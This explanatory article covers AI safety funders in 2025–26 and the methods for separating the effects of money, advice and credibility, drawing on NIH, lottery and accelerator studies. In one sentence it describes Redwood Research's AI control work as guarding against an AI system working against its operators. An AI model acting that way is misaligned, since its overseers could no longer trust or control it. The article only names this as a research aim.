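# How funding helps AI safety organisations: money, expertise and credibility

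## What AI safety funders provide besides money

AI safety organisations are groups, most of them non-profits, that try to reduce the risks from advanced AI systems. Few of them sell anything, so they depend on grants from foundations, wealthy individuals, companies and, increasingly, governments. Funders often provide more than money. Their staff may comment on a group's plan, introduce it to useful people and check on its progress, and outsiders notice when a well-known funder has chosen it. If the group later does well, the cause could be the money, the funder's help or the funder's reputation, or the group might have done well anyway.

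In 2019 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gave $250,000 to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that was then a side project of some Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, cites MATS in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) as an example of how early bets compound. The money may explain the programme's growth, but backing from the best-known funder in a tiny field may also have helped the students attract mentors and later donors. Students who started a research programme on their own initiative might well have found the money somewhere else.

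MATS and BlueDot Impact bring new people into the field. BlueDot began as a course provider in 2022 and now also makes grants. Other groups do technical research. Redwood Research, for example, works on AI control, which means finding ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its operators. Evaluation groups measure what AI systems can do. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete, and Epoch AI runs benchmarks and tracks the pace of AI progress. Governance groups, such as the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, work on laws, institutions and international agreements.

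### Who pays

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Many of these commitments cover several years, so the field will not spend the full $1 billion in 2026. For example, Redwood's latest grant of more than $70 million covers two years, and Epoch AI's $68 million covers three. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

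The table shows the eight funders that expect to give at least $40 million in 2026. Coefficient's figures are its own. The others come from the 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a small online grant platform and the best source on funders other than Coefficient.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
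|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | A target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Expected payments from its main 2026 round |
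| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in its AI resilience programme, but it had not published a list of them by November. Manifund gives a higher 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, because it adds up two public grant lists that differ in scope from Coefficient's own total. With that figure, all thirteen funders in the bulletin come to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some money twice because a few of the funders give to each other.

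Some funders also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is funding the rest. Both men are backing Lightcone Commons. A group with grants from all three funders has passed three separate reviews, but most of its money may come from two or three people.

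Governments and companies now support AI safety work too. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. In October, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British research on the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources*.

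### The three channels

A channel, here, is one route by which a grant changes what the recipient achieves.

The money channel is the effect of the resources a grant pays for, such as salaries, computing and time. BlueDot Impact's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 grants that averaged about $650. Most went on computing and API credits, which buy access to a company's AI models. Someone who has designed an experiment and is a few hundred dollars short of running it needs nothing else from a funder, so these grants are close to a pure case of the money channel. However, most of the recipients had taken BlueDot's courses or helped to teach them, so they had already benefited from its teaching and contacts.

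The advice channel, which some writers call the expertise channel, is the effect of the funder's expertise through feedback on plans, management help, introductions and oversight. BlueDot's larger grants for people moving into the field full-time are an example. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, recipients send weekly updates and talk regularly with a contact at BlueDot about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. One of those conversations might lead a recipient to drop a weak research direction in the second month, which the stipend alone would not do. The conversations could also do harm if the contact misjudges which direction is weak, and the weekly updates take time even when the advice is good.

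The credibility channel is the effect of other people learning that a funder chose the recipient. Economists call it certification. When Canada and Germany announced their support, LawZero (2026) told the press that the investment "signals strong confidence in LawZero's technical approach". BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the cash will pay for researchers, computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin, which are all effects of the money channel. If a researcher takes a job there because two governments vouched for it, or a third government contributes for the same reason, that is an effect of the credibility channel. The statement is the recipient's own publicity, so it is evidence of how LawZero would like people to see the grant, but not that anyone saw it that way. Because Bengio is already known as a Turing Award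 winner, an unknown group would probably gain more from the same endorsement than he does.

There is some reason to think that other donors watch for such signals. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of an earlier fast-grant programme, described "donor-chicken" as a problem, in which each donor waits to see whether another will fund a group first. Outside AI, the head of the European Investment Fund has said that its backing of a defence fund could act as a "seal of approval" to other investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU backs deeptech defence start-ups with record €50m investment pledge*. But a first grant could end donor-chicken either through credibility, because other donors trust the first funder's judgement, or through the money itself, because they had only worried that the project would never raise enough to start.

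### Offers that combine them

A bundle is two or more of these components delivered together, so an observer sees only their combined effect. Many offers open to AI safety groups in 2026 are bundles, and funders advertise them that way.

Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin. In the launch announcement, GTR Foundation's *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026), he promises capital, experience and a network. The fund tailors its support, so one grantee might get a first payment for research or computing and another several years of help building an organisation. It can also provide strategic advice and access to leading researchers and companies. Manifund lists operational support too, but counts only four people on the fund's staff, including Beckers and his sister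 Lisa. With €7–17 million to distribute each year, four people cannot spend very long with each grantee, so the advice may be less substantial than it sounds. The foundation also hopes the fund will draw other donors' attention to the field.

BlueDot's seed grants provide $20,000 to $200,000 for the first 6–12 months of a new project or organisation. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* reports 19 of them so far, worth $1.5 million in total. Recipients can also get introductions to later funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. An introduction gives a new group advice about whom to approach, and also credibility, because it shows Coefficient that BlueDot thought well enough of the group to fund it. Coefficient has reason to take that seriously, having given BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025. If the group then wins a large grant from Coefficient, the advice or the credibility may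 have helped, or the seed money may simply have paid for work good enough to win the grant by itself.

Halcyon Futures goes furthest beyond giving money. Its founder, Mike McCormick, came from venture capital, and it makes grants, invests in companies and helps people found new organisations. According to Manifund, it offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers, up to $3 million to new non-profits, and investments of up to $5 million, sometimes much more. In MATS's call for research fellows, *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, the priority for generalists is to sort through thousands of people in Halcyon's contacts database and match them with companies in its portfolio. Granted AI, a grant-search site, also lists co-founder introductions, board seats and operational support, though it is a third party and may have some details wrong. Halcyon says it has launched 30 organisations,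 with $500 million in later funding. Without Halcyon, an organisation it helped to found might never have existed, or the same founder might have started it a year later with someone else's money.

Some funders are reluctant to give money without other support. Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* offers money, office space, community and computing. According to Granted AI's copy of the call, applicants could choose among these types of support, but Foresight would consider requests for funding alone "only in exceptional cases". Surplus, a new incubator for software start-ups, promises "seed funding, advice, peers, intros, and space to focus", according to *Find funding fast*. The British government's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund, may also add computing and expert guidance to its grants.

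### Choosing good grantees and improving them

A funder whose grantees do well may be good at helping organisations or good at picking ones that need little help, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Suppose a funder backs 100 groups and turns down 100 others. Three years later, 80 of the backed groups are thriving, compared with 40 of the others. If 70 of the backed groups would have thrived without the grant, the funder made a difference to 10 of them. The other 30 points of the 40-point gap are a selection effect, which arises because the funder picked stronger applicants.

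If money helps strong groups more than weak ones, a funder that can tell them apart gets more for each dollar. But choosing strong groups doesn't show that the funder's advice or name had any effect, and funders' own accounts tend not to separate selection from support. GTR, for example, says that since 2023 it has identified and supported exceptional people and organisations early, including Apollo Research. Identifying them is a form of selection, so only the support could have changed what they did.

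BlueDot Impact requires applicants for its career grants to explain how the money would change the timing, focus, ambition, quality or likelihood of their career move. They do not have to show that the move would be impossible without the grant. This is the right question to ask, but the answers are less useful as evidence because they are predictions from people who want the grant.

At Coefficient, choosing grantees now overlaps more with improving them. Berger's letter says that for many of its best grants, staff had to recruit a founder or in effect incubate an organisation before there was anything to fund. He writes that this takes far more labour per dollar at the start but can produce greater benefits later. Coefficient's grantmakers also press existing grantees to think bigger, and it cites Redwood and Epoch AI, which both received new grants, as groups they encouraged to propose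 larger plans. It is hard to tell whether this advice was good, because the people suggesting a bigger plan were also in a position to get it funded, which gave grantees an obvious reason to agree. Berger warns of a similar danger, the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors, although they often know their own field better.

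### What a funder would do with the answer

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. A funder in that position has to decide how its staff should spend their time, and the answer depends on whether its money, expertise or credibility helps AI safety organisations most.

If funders help mostly by providing money, they should provide it quickly and otherwise leave people alone. Coefficient has moved some way in this direction. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Shorter investigations may lead to worse choices and leave less time for comments that would have improved the plan.

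If advice matters more, the funder should hire experienced people and give each of them fewer grantees. How much an extra dollar can do without such help depends on what is scarce, and funders disagree about that. Berger writes that by early 2025 the main bottlenecks in technical AI safety were funding and talent. BlueDot Impact writes in *The Bridge*, its page for a planned career programme, that the field's biggest bottleneck "isn't ideas or funding" but getting the right people to commit fully. When EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it wrote that its niche needs many more funders, evaluators and organisations. All three describe shortages that their own programmes would help fill, so none of these statements is strong evidence on its own.

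If credibility matters most, a small grant with a public explanation could achieve nearly as much as a large one, and a grant that nobody hears about would lose most of its value. Some of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are not public, so only people who find out about them privately can treat them as endorsements. Coefficient would also have to be selective, because if it funded every group in the field, other donors could not use its support to judge any of them. In its *Request for Proposals* for new funds in global health and wellbeing, Coefficient already says it will consider both how applicants would use its grant and whether they could attract $100 million or more from others. If its own endorsement is what brings in that later money, Coefficient is partly judging applicants on an advantage that its grant would give them.

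## How the effects of money, advice and credibility can be told apart

Suppose a small research group applies for a grant that would bring money, advice and credibility. Let Y(m, a, c) be the number of papers the group would write over the next three years, where m is 1 if the group gets the money and 0 if it does not, and a and c work the same way for advice and credibility. There are eight possible outcomes, from Y(0, 0, 0), where the group gets none of the three, to Y(1, 1, 1), where it gets all of them. Only one of the eight will happen, so researchers have to estimate the other seven, called counterfactuals, from what happens to other groups.

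An effect is the difference between two of these outcomes:

- Money alone: Y(1, 0, 0) − Y(0, 0, 0)
- Advice alone: Y(0, 1, 0) − Y(0, 0, 0)
- Credibility alone: Y(0, 0, 1) − Y(0, 0, 0)
- The bundle: Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(0, 0, 0)
- Advice added to a grant that already brings money and credibility: Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(1, 0, 1)

A funder deciding whether to hire more advisers needs to know Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(1, 0, 1), the effect of advice on groups that also have money and credibility, because its grantees will have both anyway. Advice alone could have a much smaller effect if a group without money cannot act on it.

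Statisticians call this way of defining effects the potential-outcomes approach. *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) applies it to experiments with several components that are each present or absent. The notation does not distinguish $20,000 from $2 million, or good advice from bad. It also assumes that one group's results do not depend on who else got a grant.

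### Selection

Suppose the applicants a funder chooses would each write 8 papers without a grant, and the applicants it rejects would each write 5. If a grant adds 2 papers, the chosen applicants write 10 each and the rejected ones write 5. Someone who simply compared the two groups would attribute all 5 extra papers to the grant, but 3 of them are a selection effect, because the chosen applicants would have written 3 more anyway (8 − 5).

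Researchers often try to remove the selection effect by matching grantees with rejected applicants who look similar on paper. This works only if they can match on everything that both impressed the funder and affects later success. YouWiN!, a Nigerian business-plan competition, provides a rare check because its organisers chose some winners by score and others by lottery. McKenzie (2015), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, found that winning the lottery added 5.2 workers to a new firm and 4.4 to an existing one after three years. When he instead matched the top-scoring winners with lottery losers on traits such as age, education and wealth, the estimates were 7.0 and 7.3. He thinks the matching probably failed to remove all of the selection effect. The top scorers might instead have gained more from their grants, but within the lottery, people with higher scores gained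 no more than the others by the third year.

### Complementarity

Even without any selection, credit is hard to divide between money and advice. Suppose money alone would add 2 papers, advice alone would add 1, and both together would add 6, perhaps because the money pays for experiments and the advice stops the group from running the wrong ones. The complementarity between money and advice is then 3 papers, the amount by which their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

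The number of the 6 papers credited to money depends on whether money or advice is counted first. If money comes first, it gets 2 papers and advice gets 4. If advice comes first, it gets 1 and money gets 5. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over the possible orders, which gives money 3.5 papers and advice 2.5. This is a sensible way to split credit if someone has to, but no group here would write 3.5 more papers if it got the money, or 3.5 fewer if it lost it. The difference would be 2 papers for a group without advice and 5 for a group with it.

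There may therefore be no single answer to how much of the gain was due to money. The effect of adding advice can be stated once the funder specifies who would get it. Advice would lead to 4 more papers from a group that has the money and 1 more from a group that does not. These effects are not shares of the total gain and need not add up to it. A fully supported group would produce 5 fewer papers without the money and 4 fewer without the advice, although the whole gain was only 6. A funder deciding whether to advise a group that already has the money only has to compare the 4 extra papers with the cost of the adviser's time.

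### Designs that separate the channels

Researchers can use at least seven designs to estimate these differences.

| Design | What it can identify | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Factorial trial | Each component alone and in combination | The funder can deliver each component without the others |
| Regression discontinuity | The bundle, for applicants near the cut-off | Applicants just above and just below the line are alike |
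| Label without funds | Credibility alone | Outsiders read the label as they would read a grant |
| Showing or hiding the funder's name | How an audience responds to the name | The audience does not already know who the funder is |
| Reception of work finished before the award | Credibility's effect on attention | Nothing else about the award draws attention to old work |
| Funding lottery | Mostly money, for applicants who passed review | Outsiders know that chance picked the winners |
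| Sudden withdrawal of funds | Losing money after advice and credibility have arrived | The funder's reason for stopping has nothing to do with the grantee |

A factorial trial of money and advice randomly assigns applicants to four groups, which get money, advice, both or neither. Random assignment removes the selection effect, and the four groups' average outcomes are enough to calculate each effect and the complementarity. Adding credibility makes eight groups, some of which are awkward to create. For example, a funder would have to publicly praise applicants it declined to fund in order to give them credibility without money. Letting applicants choose their own support, as Foresight Institute does, can't replace random assignment, because people who ask for office space may differ from people who ask for computing. Studies of accelerators offer a rough alternative. *The effects of business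 accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) used selection cut-offs at Start-Up Chile to study cash and office space with and without business schooling.

Factorial trials also need many participants. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals and found that 19 left interactions out of their main analysis (complementarity is a positive interaction). When they reanalysed the 15 of these with available data and included the interactions, 29 of 55 statistically significant results were no longer significant.

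In the example above, if half of the groups in a trial get advice, an analysis that ignores complementarity estimates the effect of money at 3.5 papers, halfway between its effect without advice (2) and with advice (5). This is the same as the Shapley value. If the experimenter chooses to advise only a quarter of the groups, the estimate falls to 2.75, even though money and advice have the same effects as before.

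It is even harder to measure the interaction between money and advice, meaning whether they work better together. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, detecting an interaction half as large as a main effect takes a sample eight times as big. If 200 grantees were enough to detect the effect of money, detecting the interaction would take 1,600. If a smaller trial finds a significant interaction, the estimate will probably be too large. Experimenters who care only about the separate effects can drop the group that gets both and enlarge the others, but then they can't measure the interaction.

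Regression discontinuity can be used without an experiment if a funder ranks its applicants and keeps the rankings. It assumes that luck largely decides who lands just above the funding cutoff. There is good evidence for this in science funding. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study which estimated that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out under different reviewers, and that only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have won every time.

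However, winners near the line get the money, the advice and the funder's name all at once. In *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022) compared small firms on either side of the line in a European Union grant programme, but they needed further tests to separate the effect of the money from that of certification. Results from such comparisons also apply only to applicants near the line, so they may not hold for a funder's strongest grantees.

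Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, estimated that a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. Part of their explanation is that research funding is a competitive market, so a good scientist rejected by one agency may find money elsewhere. If so, the study measured the effect of winning this particular grant, and the effect of having any funding could be much larger.

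A study should also follow all the applicants near the funding line, including those who give up after being rejected. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true* describes the Research on Research Institute's (RoRI's) analysis of over 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes. People who had narrowly missed a first grant had a higher citation impact when they applied again than people who had narrowly won one. RoRI thinks selection is the likely reason, rather than rejection spurring them on, because rejected researchers are more likely to reapply if their work has gone well in the meantime.

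Other designs try to isolate the effect of credibility. Some funders give a label without any money, as the EU did with its Seal of Excellence. Santoleri and colleagues found that the seal did not improve firms' performance. But outsiders may take "good enough to fund, but not funded" as faint praise. A label's value may also depend on money. An endorsement might attract excellent job applicants, but a group with no money cannot hire them, so a label that has no effect alone could still be valuable alongside a grant.

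An experimenter can also show the funder's name to some people and hide it from others. In the experiment reported in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, the jobs site AngelList randomly told some job seekers that a start-up had a top-tier investor. The start-up's money and advice were the same either way, so any difference in job seekers' interest must come from the information. But interest may not turn into good hires. In a small field, most of the audience may also already know who funds whom, in which case hiding the name achieves little.

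Another option is to track citations to papers that the grantee published before the award. The award cannot improve those papers, so if their citations rise afterwards, credibility is the natural explanation. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) used this approach with scientists who became Howard Hughes investigators, a prestigious American appointment, and found a small, short-lived boost in citations. Money could still cause some of the rise, for example if the grantee spends it on conference trips and talks about the old papers there.

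When a funder collapses or closes a programme, researchers can compare the grantees that lost money with similar ones that did not. The grantees that lost money keep what they learned from the funder and perhaps some of its prestige, so the comparison comes closest to Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(0, 1, 1). In the example with money and advice, this would give 5 papers for the effect of money, whereas a trial giving cash to unadvised groups would give 2. Both estimates would be correct, because money has a larger effect on groups that have had advice. A sudden loss can also do damage that never getting the grant would not, because the group may have to dismiss staff and abandon half-finished projects. If the funder collapsed in a scandal, its former grantees may also lose credibility.

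### What funding lotteries have found

In most funding lotteries, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder then draws the winners at random from those. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), funders that have adopted this method include the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy.

The draw removes the selection effect, and it should also weaken the effect of credibility. Everyone in the draw passed the same review, so outsiders who know this learn nothing about a winner's quality from the draw. There is some evidence that lottery awards reveal less about applicants. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, describes an evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which found that adding a lottery made awards less closely aligned with applicants' past citations.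 *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) predicts that open randomness might also lead administrators to give grants less weight when they judge researchers. Winning probably still adds some credibility, because if the funder names only the winners, outsiders learn that they passed the review but not which losing applicants passed it too.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted grant applicants in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 5% fewer papers than the losers (95% interval from 33% fewer to 39% more) and received 6% more citations (from 21% fewer to 43% more). A study of this size could easily miss an effect like the one in the selection example, where the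 grant raised output by 25%, from 8 papers to 10. On the website of HERC, Oxford's health economics centre, Philip Clarke, one of the study's researchers, calls the results inconclusive and describes the study as a proof of concept.

Clarke and Barnett are now working on a larger lottery at the British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research in the UK. The 2025–26 round made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If around 60% of applicants passed the quality threshold, as in earlier rounds, roughly 700 people entered the draw, about eight times as many as in the New Zealand study. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) explains that the first three years were too short to judge the research, because each grant can last two years, and that the trial will now run to 2028. The grants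 are worth at most £10,000, so even a precise result would be weak evidence about grants that pay salaries. Applications also rose by about 70% after the lottery began, so the people in the draw may differ from those who applied before.

The Nigerian competition is much more informative. Almost 24,000 people applied, and the organisers invited 6,000 of them to a four-day course on writing a business plan. They drew 729 winners from 1,841 semi-finalists, all of whom had taken the course, and gave each winner about $50,000. Three years later, 54% of the losers who had applied to start a firm were running one, and winning raised that share by 37 percentage points. Among applicants who already had a firm, 76% of the losers' firms survived, and winning raised that share by 20 points. In surveys over five years, reported in a later version of McKenzie's paper, winners were still over 20 points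 more likely to have a firm with ten or more workers.

McKenzie then looked for signs of the other channels. Winners were no more likely than losers to have a mentor, and they did not discuss business with more fellow owners or feel more confident in their abilities. They also did not attract more outside investors, and at one point winners with existing firms were slightly less likely than their losing counterparts to have had a formal loan. The winners did buy more equipment and hire more people. He concludes that the grants worked mainly by paying for those things, which is the money channel.

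This is strong evidence that money mattered, but it leaves some room for advice. McKenzie also compared people just above and just below the cut-off for the course, and found that the course alone had no effect. However, everyone in the lottery had taken the course, so the lottery measured only what money did for trained people, and the course may have helped the winners spend it well. The organisers also exercised some oversight, paying the grants in four instalments and releasing the last two only when a firm had met targets for sales and hiring. However much credibility a grant gave a firm, it could not have attracted much outside finance, because little was available. Only 2% of the losers with new firms and 6% of those with existing firms got a loan in any given year.

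### When one channel feeds another

In the notation, credibility comes with the award, but good work also earns credibility. Suppose a group gets a grant that nobody hears about, publishes a strong paper a year later and then gets a grant from a second funder. The second funder is responding to the group's reputation, which the first funder's money made possible. An analyst who saw only the two grants might attribute the second to the first funder's name. To avoid this mistake, the analyst might compare only groups with equally good publication records, but the estimate would then leave out much of the money's effect.

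Santoleri and colleagues found that firms that won EU grants became more likely to attract private investors, and that most of the increase came from firms that patented something after the competition. They think the money paid for the technology and the patent then impressed investors. That is plausible, but the firms that went on to patent may have been better all along.

Repeated success in winning grants can also be mistaken for an effect of credibility. RoRI found that researchers who win funding early are more likely to win it later, mainly because they apply more often, not because reviewers favour them. Timing can help to separate the effects. If job applications or donations jump in the week after a grant is announced, before the grantee has spent any of the money, the work it funds cannot be the cause.

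### When one grantee's gain is another's loss

Most of these designs compare grantees with people who got no grant, so they can mislead if the grant affects those people too. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart studied articles on the same topics as the work of new Howard Hughes investigators. After the appointments, citations to these neighbouring articles fell by about 7% a year relative to other articles from the same journal issues. Articles by the investigators' past collaborators did not show this decline, and in the least-cited fields citations to neighbouring articles rose. A young field might therefore gain as a whole when one of its members wins an award, while in an established field the winner seems to draw attention away from colleagues.

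This was less of a problem for the Nigerian study, because its entrants were scattered across many industries in a country of 170 million people. McKenzie found little sign that winning helped firms less where they faced more competition. The problem is more worrying when two AI safety groups want to hire the same few experienced researchers. If a grant lets one group hire a researcher away from the other, the gap in their staff numbers widens by two, although the field has no more researchers than before.

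## What the money itself does

A grant leads to more research only if the recipient can use it to get staff, computing power and working time. Hiring is often the slowest step, and a group may find nobody suitable even when it can pay well.

Computing is quicker to buy, but it is of little use unless someone has time to design the experiments and study the results. Sometimes skilled people are the ones waiting for equipment. In *Existential dread* (2026), a survey of American physics students and faculty about changes in federal funding, a junior researcher wrote that there isn't always money to repair or replace broken instruments quickly. A small grant could do a lot for a lab like that, because other funders already pay its salaries.

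Grants can also free researchers from looking for money. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how cautious reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lead biologists to submit many applications and resubmit them several times, which takes time away from research. A funder that asks for long proposals and frequent reports reduces the research time its grant pays for.

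How long the money lasts also matters, because a research team takes longer to build than to lose. If a group has only six months of funding left, its staff may start looking for more secure jobs, even if the next grant later arrives on time. A longer grant avoids this, but it can also keep a failing project going.

Finally, money is worth more if researchers can change direction when they learn something. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, on gene targeting in mammalian cells. He spent most of his effort on it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi thought he would have lost his funding if the project had failed. People remember his story because the project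 succeeded, and we can't tell from it how many scientists ignored their reviewers and failed.

### What one grant adds to a scientist's output

The NIH ranks applications and funds them in order until the budget runs out. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used this cut-off to study applications from 1980 to 2000. They estimated that a grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to one extra paper in five years, which looks like a very poor return.

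However, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) found that, within five years, an average of about seven papers acknowledged each NIH grant that had narrowly won funding. If seven papers credit a grant but winning it adds only one paper to the scientist's total, the scientist would probably have published about six papers without it, perhaps on other topics or with other money. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover slightly different grants and a paper can credit several funders.

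Studies of other funders have also found small effects. Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, estimated that grants from New Zealand's Marsden Fund raised a researcher's annual publications by 3–5% and citation-weighted publications by 5–8%. They found no systematic evidence that reviewers' scores in the final round predicted which proposals would do well. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study that weighted successful and unsuccessful applicants to make them comparable, found no significant effect on publications or citations, although the winners later received more research income.

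In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, applicants who narrowly missed an NIH grant even seem more likely to write highly cited papers than those who narrowly won. Both groups published about the same number of papers over ten years, but in the first five, 16.1% of the near-missers' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. These figures cover only people who later applied for or received NIH grants, so the weaker near-missers may have given up and dropped out of the comparison, as in RoRI's study of narrow winners and losers. If the main effect of a grant is to keep people in science, a comparison of those who stayed won't show it.

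### What more money does for a whole research area

In their patent study, Azoulay and his colleagues examined how more public money for a whole area of biology affects companies' inventions. They used an oddity in the NIH's rules. Panels of specialists rank the applications in their own branch of science, but a separate institute for each group of diseases pays for them. The way the rankings happen to fall can therefore give an area such as cell signalling in cancer more or less money than expected.

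Suppose five proposals in that area, at $2 million each, rank close to the cancer institute's cut-off. If chance decides which ones are funded, the area can expect half of the $10 million, or $5 million. If the institute funds only two of the five, the area is $1 million short. If another area has five such proposals and three are funded, it has a windfall of $1 million. The researchers compared areas with larger and smaller windfalls. They also checked that, among funded proposals near the cut-off, a better rank did not predict more papers or patents, which supports the assumption that luck decided who got the money.

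They estimated that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area leads to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. They counted all company patents in related areas, including those that cited no NIH research, so the total would not have risen if the public money had only replaced what companies would have spent. Over half of the extra patents were mainly for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

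The estimate has a standard error of 1.4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to five patents. A second method, which uses statistical controls instead of windfalls, gives a more precise estimate of 3.6. But selection could more easily distort that estimate, for example if money and patents both flow to areas that have just had a breakthrough.

This result can be consistent with Jacob and Lefgren's. They compared scientists who won grants with scientists who didn't, and those who didn't could look for money elsewhere. They also counted only the applicant's own papers over five years, whereas the patent study includes what other people did with the research, sometimes decades later. If a grant helps a biologist make a discovery that three companies use, the biologist may publish only one more paper as a result. The NIH's name may have helped the winners' careers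 in both studies, but companies probably patent inventions based on NIH research because the research is useful, not because the NIH is prestigious.

### When another funder would have paid

Suppose funder A gives $1 million to group X, which writes 10 papers with it and would have written none without money. If A had refused, funder B would have supported X instead. Since A has already paid, B gives its $1 million to its next choice, group Y, which writes 6 papers. The two grants lead to 16 papers, compared with 10 if A had kept its money, so A's grant has led to 6 more papers, all written by Y.

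Someone who studied only group X would conclude that A's grant had no effect, because X writes 10 papers either way. For this reason, Jacob and Lefgren's small estimate does not prove that research money is wasted. A would also be wrong to take credit for all 10 of X's papers.

Replacement also affects which groups A should support. Suppose A could fund group Z, which would write 7 papers and has no other possible funder. If B is certain to rescue X, then A should choose Z, because that leads to 17 papers instead of 16. If the probability that B would rescue X is p, a grant from A to X adds 10 − 4p papers on average, which is more than Z's 7 if p is below 75%. So A can reasonably support the stronger group even when another funder would probably have done so.

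Something similar happens in biology. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso found that scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy private research organisation, submitted about 60% as many applications for standard NIH grants as comparable scientists. This leaves more NIH money for other scientists, whose work isn't included in counts of what Howard Hughes investigators achieve.

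Estimating p is harder in AI safety, partly because some funders share donors. Jaan Tallinn provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, but Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, is paying for part of its main 2026 round. If the fund turned a group down and Coefficient stepped in, Moskovitz might end up paying either way. Even if B would have stepped in a year later, A's grant still brings X's work forward by a year and may also keep X's staff from leaving in the meantime.

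### Gaps and cancellations

When the NIH is late in renewing a grant, a lab may be unable to pay people even though the money is on its way. Payroll data from American universities, linked to tax and census records, show that a funding gap of more than 30 days made people in labs that depended on a single standard NIH grant 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States, an increase of about 40%. Around half of the people who stopped working there seem to have left the country for good, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Trainees were affected most. People who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

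This is some of the clearest evidence that continuity matters. The labs still had their expertise and the NIH's approval, and many were only waiting for their money. An AI safety funder could avoid similar losses by deciding on renewals well before the current grant ends, or by paying a few months of salaries while it decides. That would cost little compared with replacing a team.

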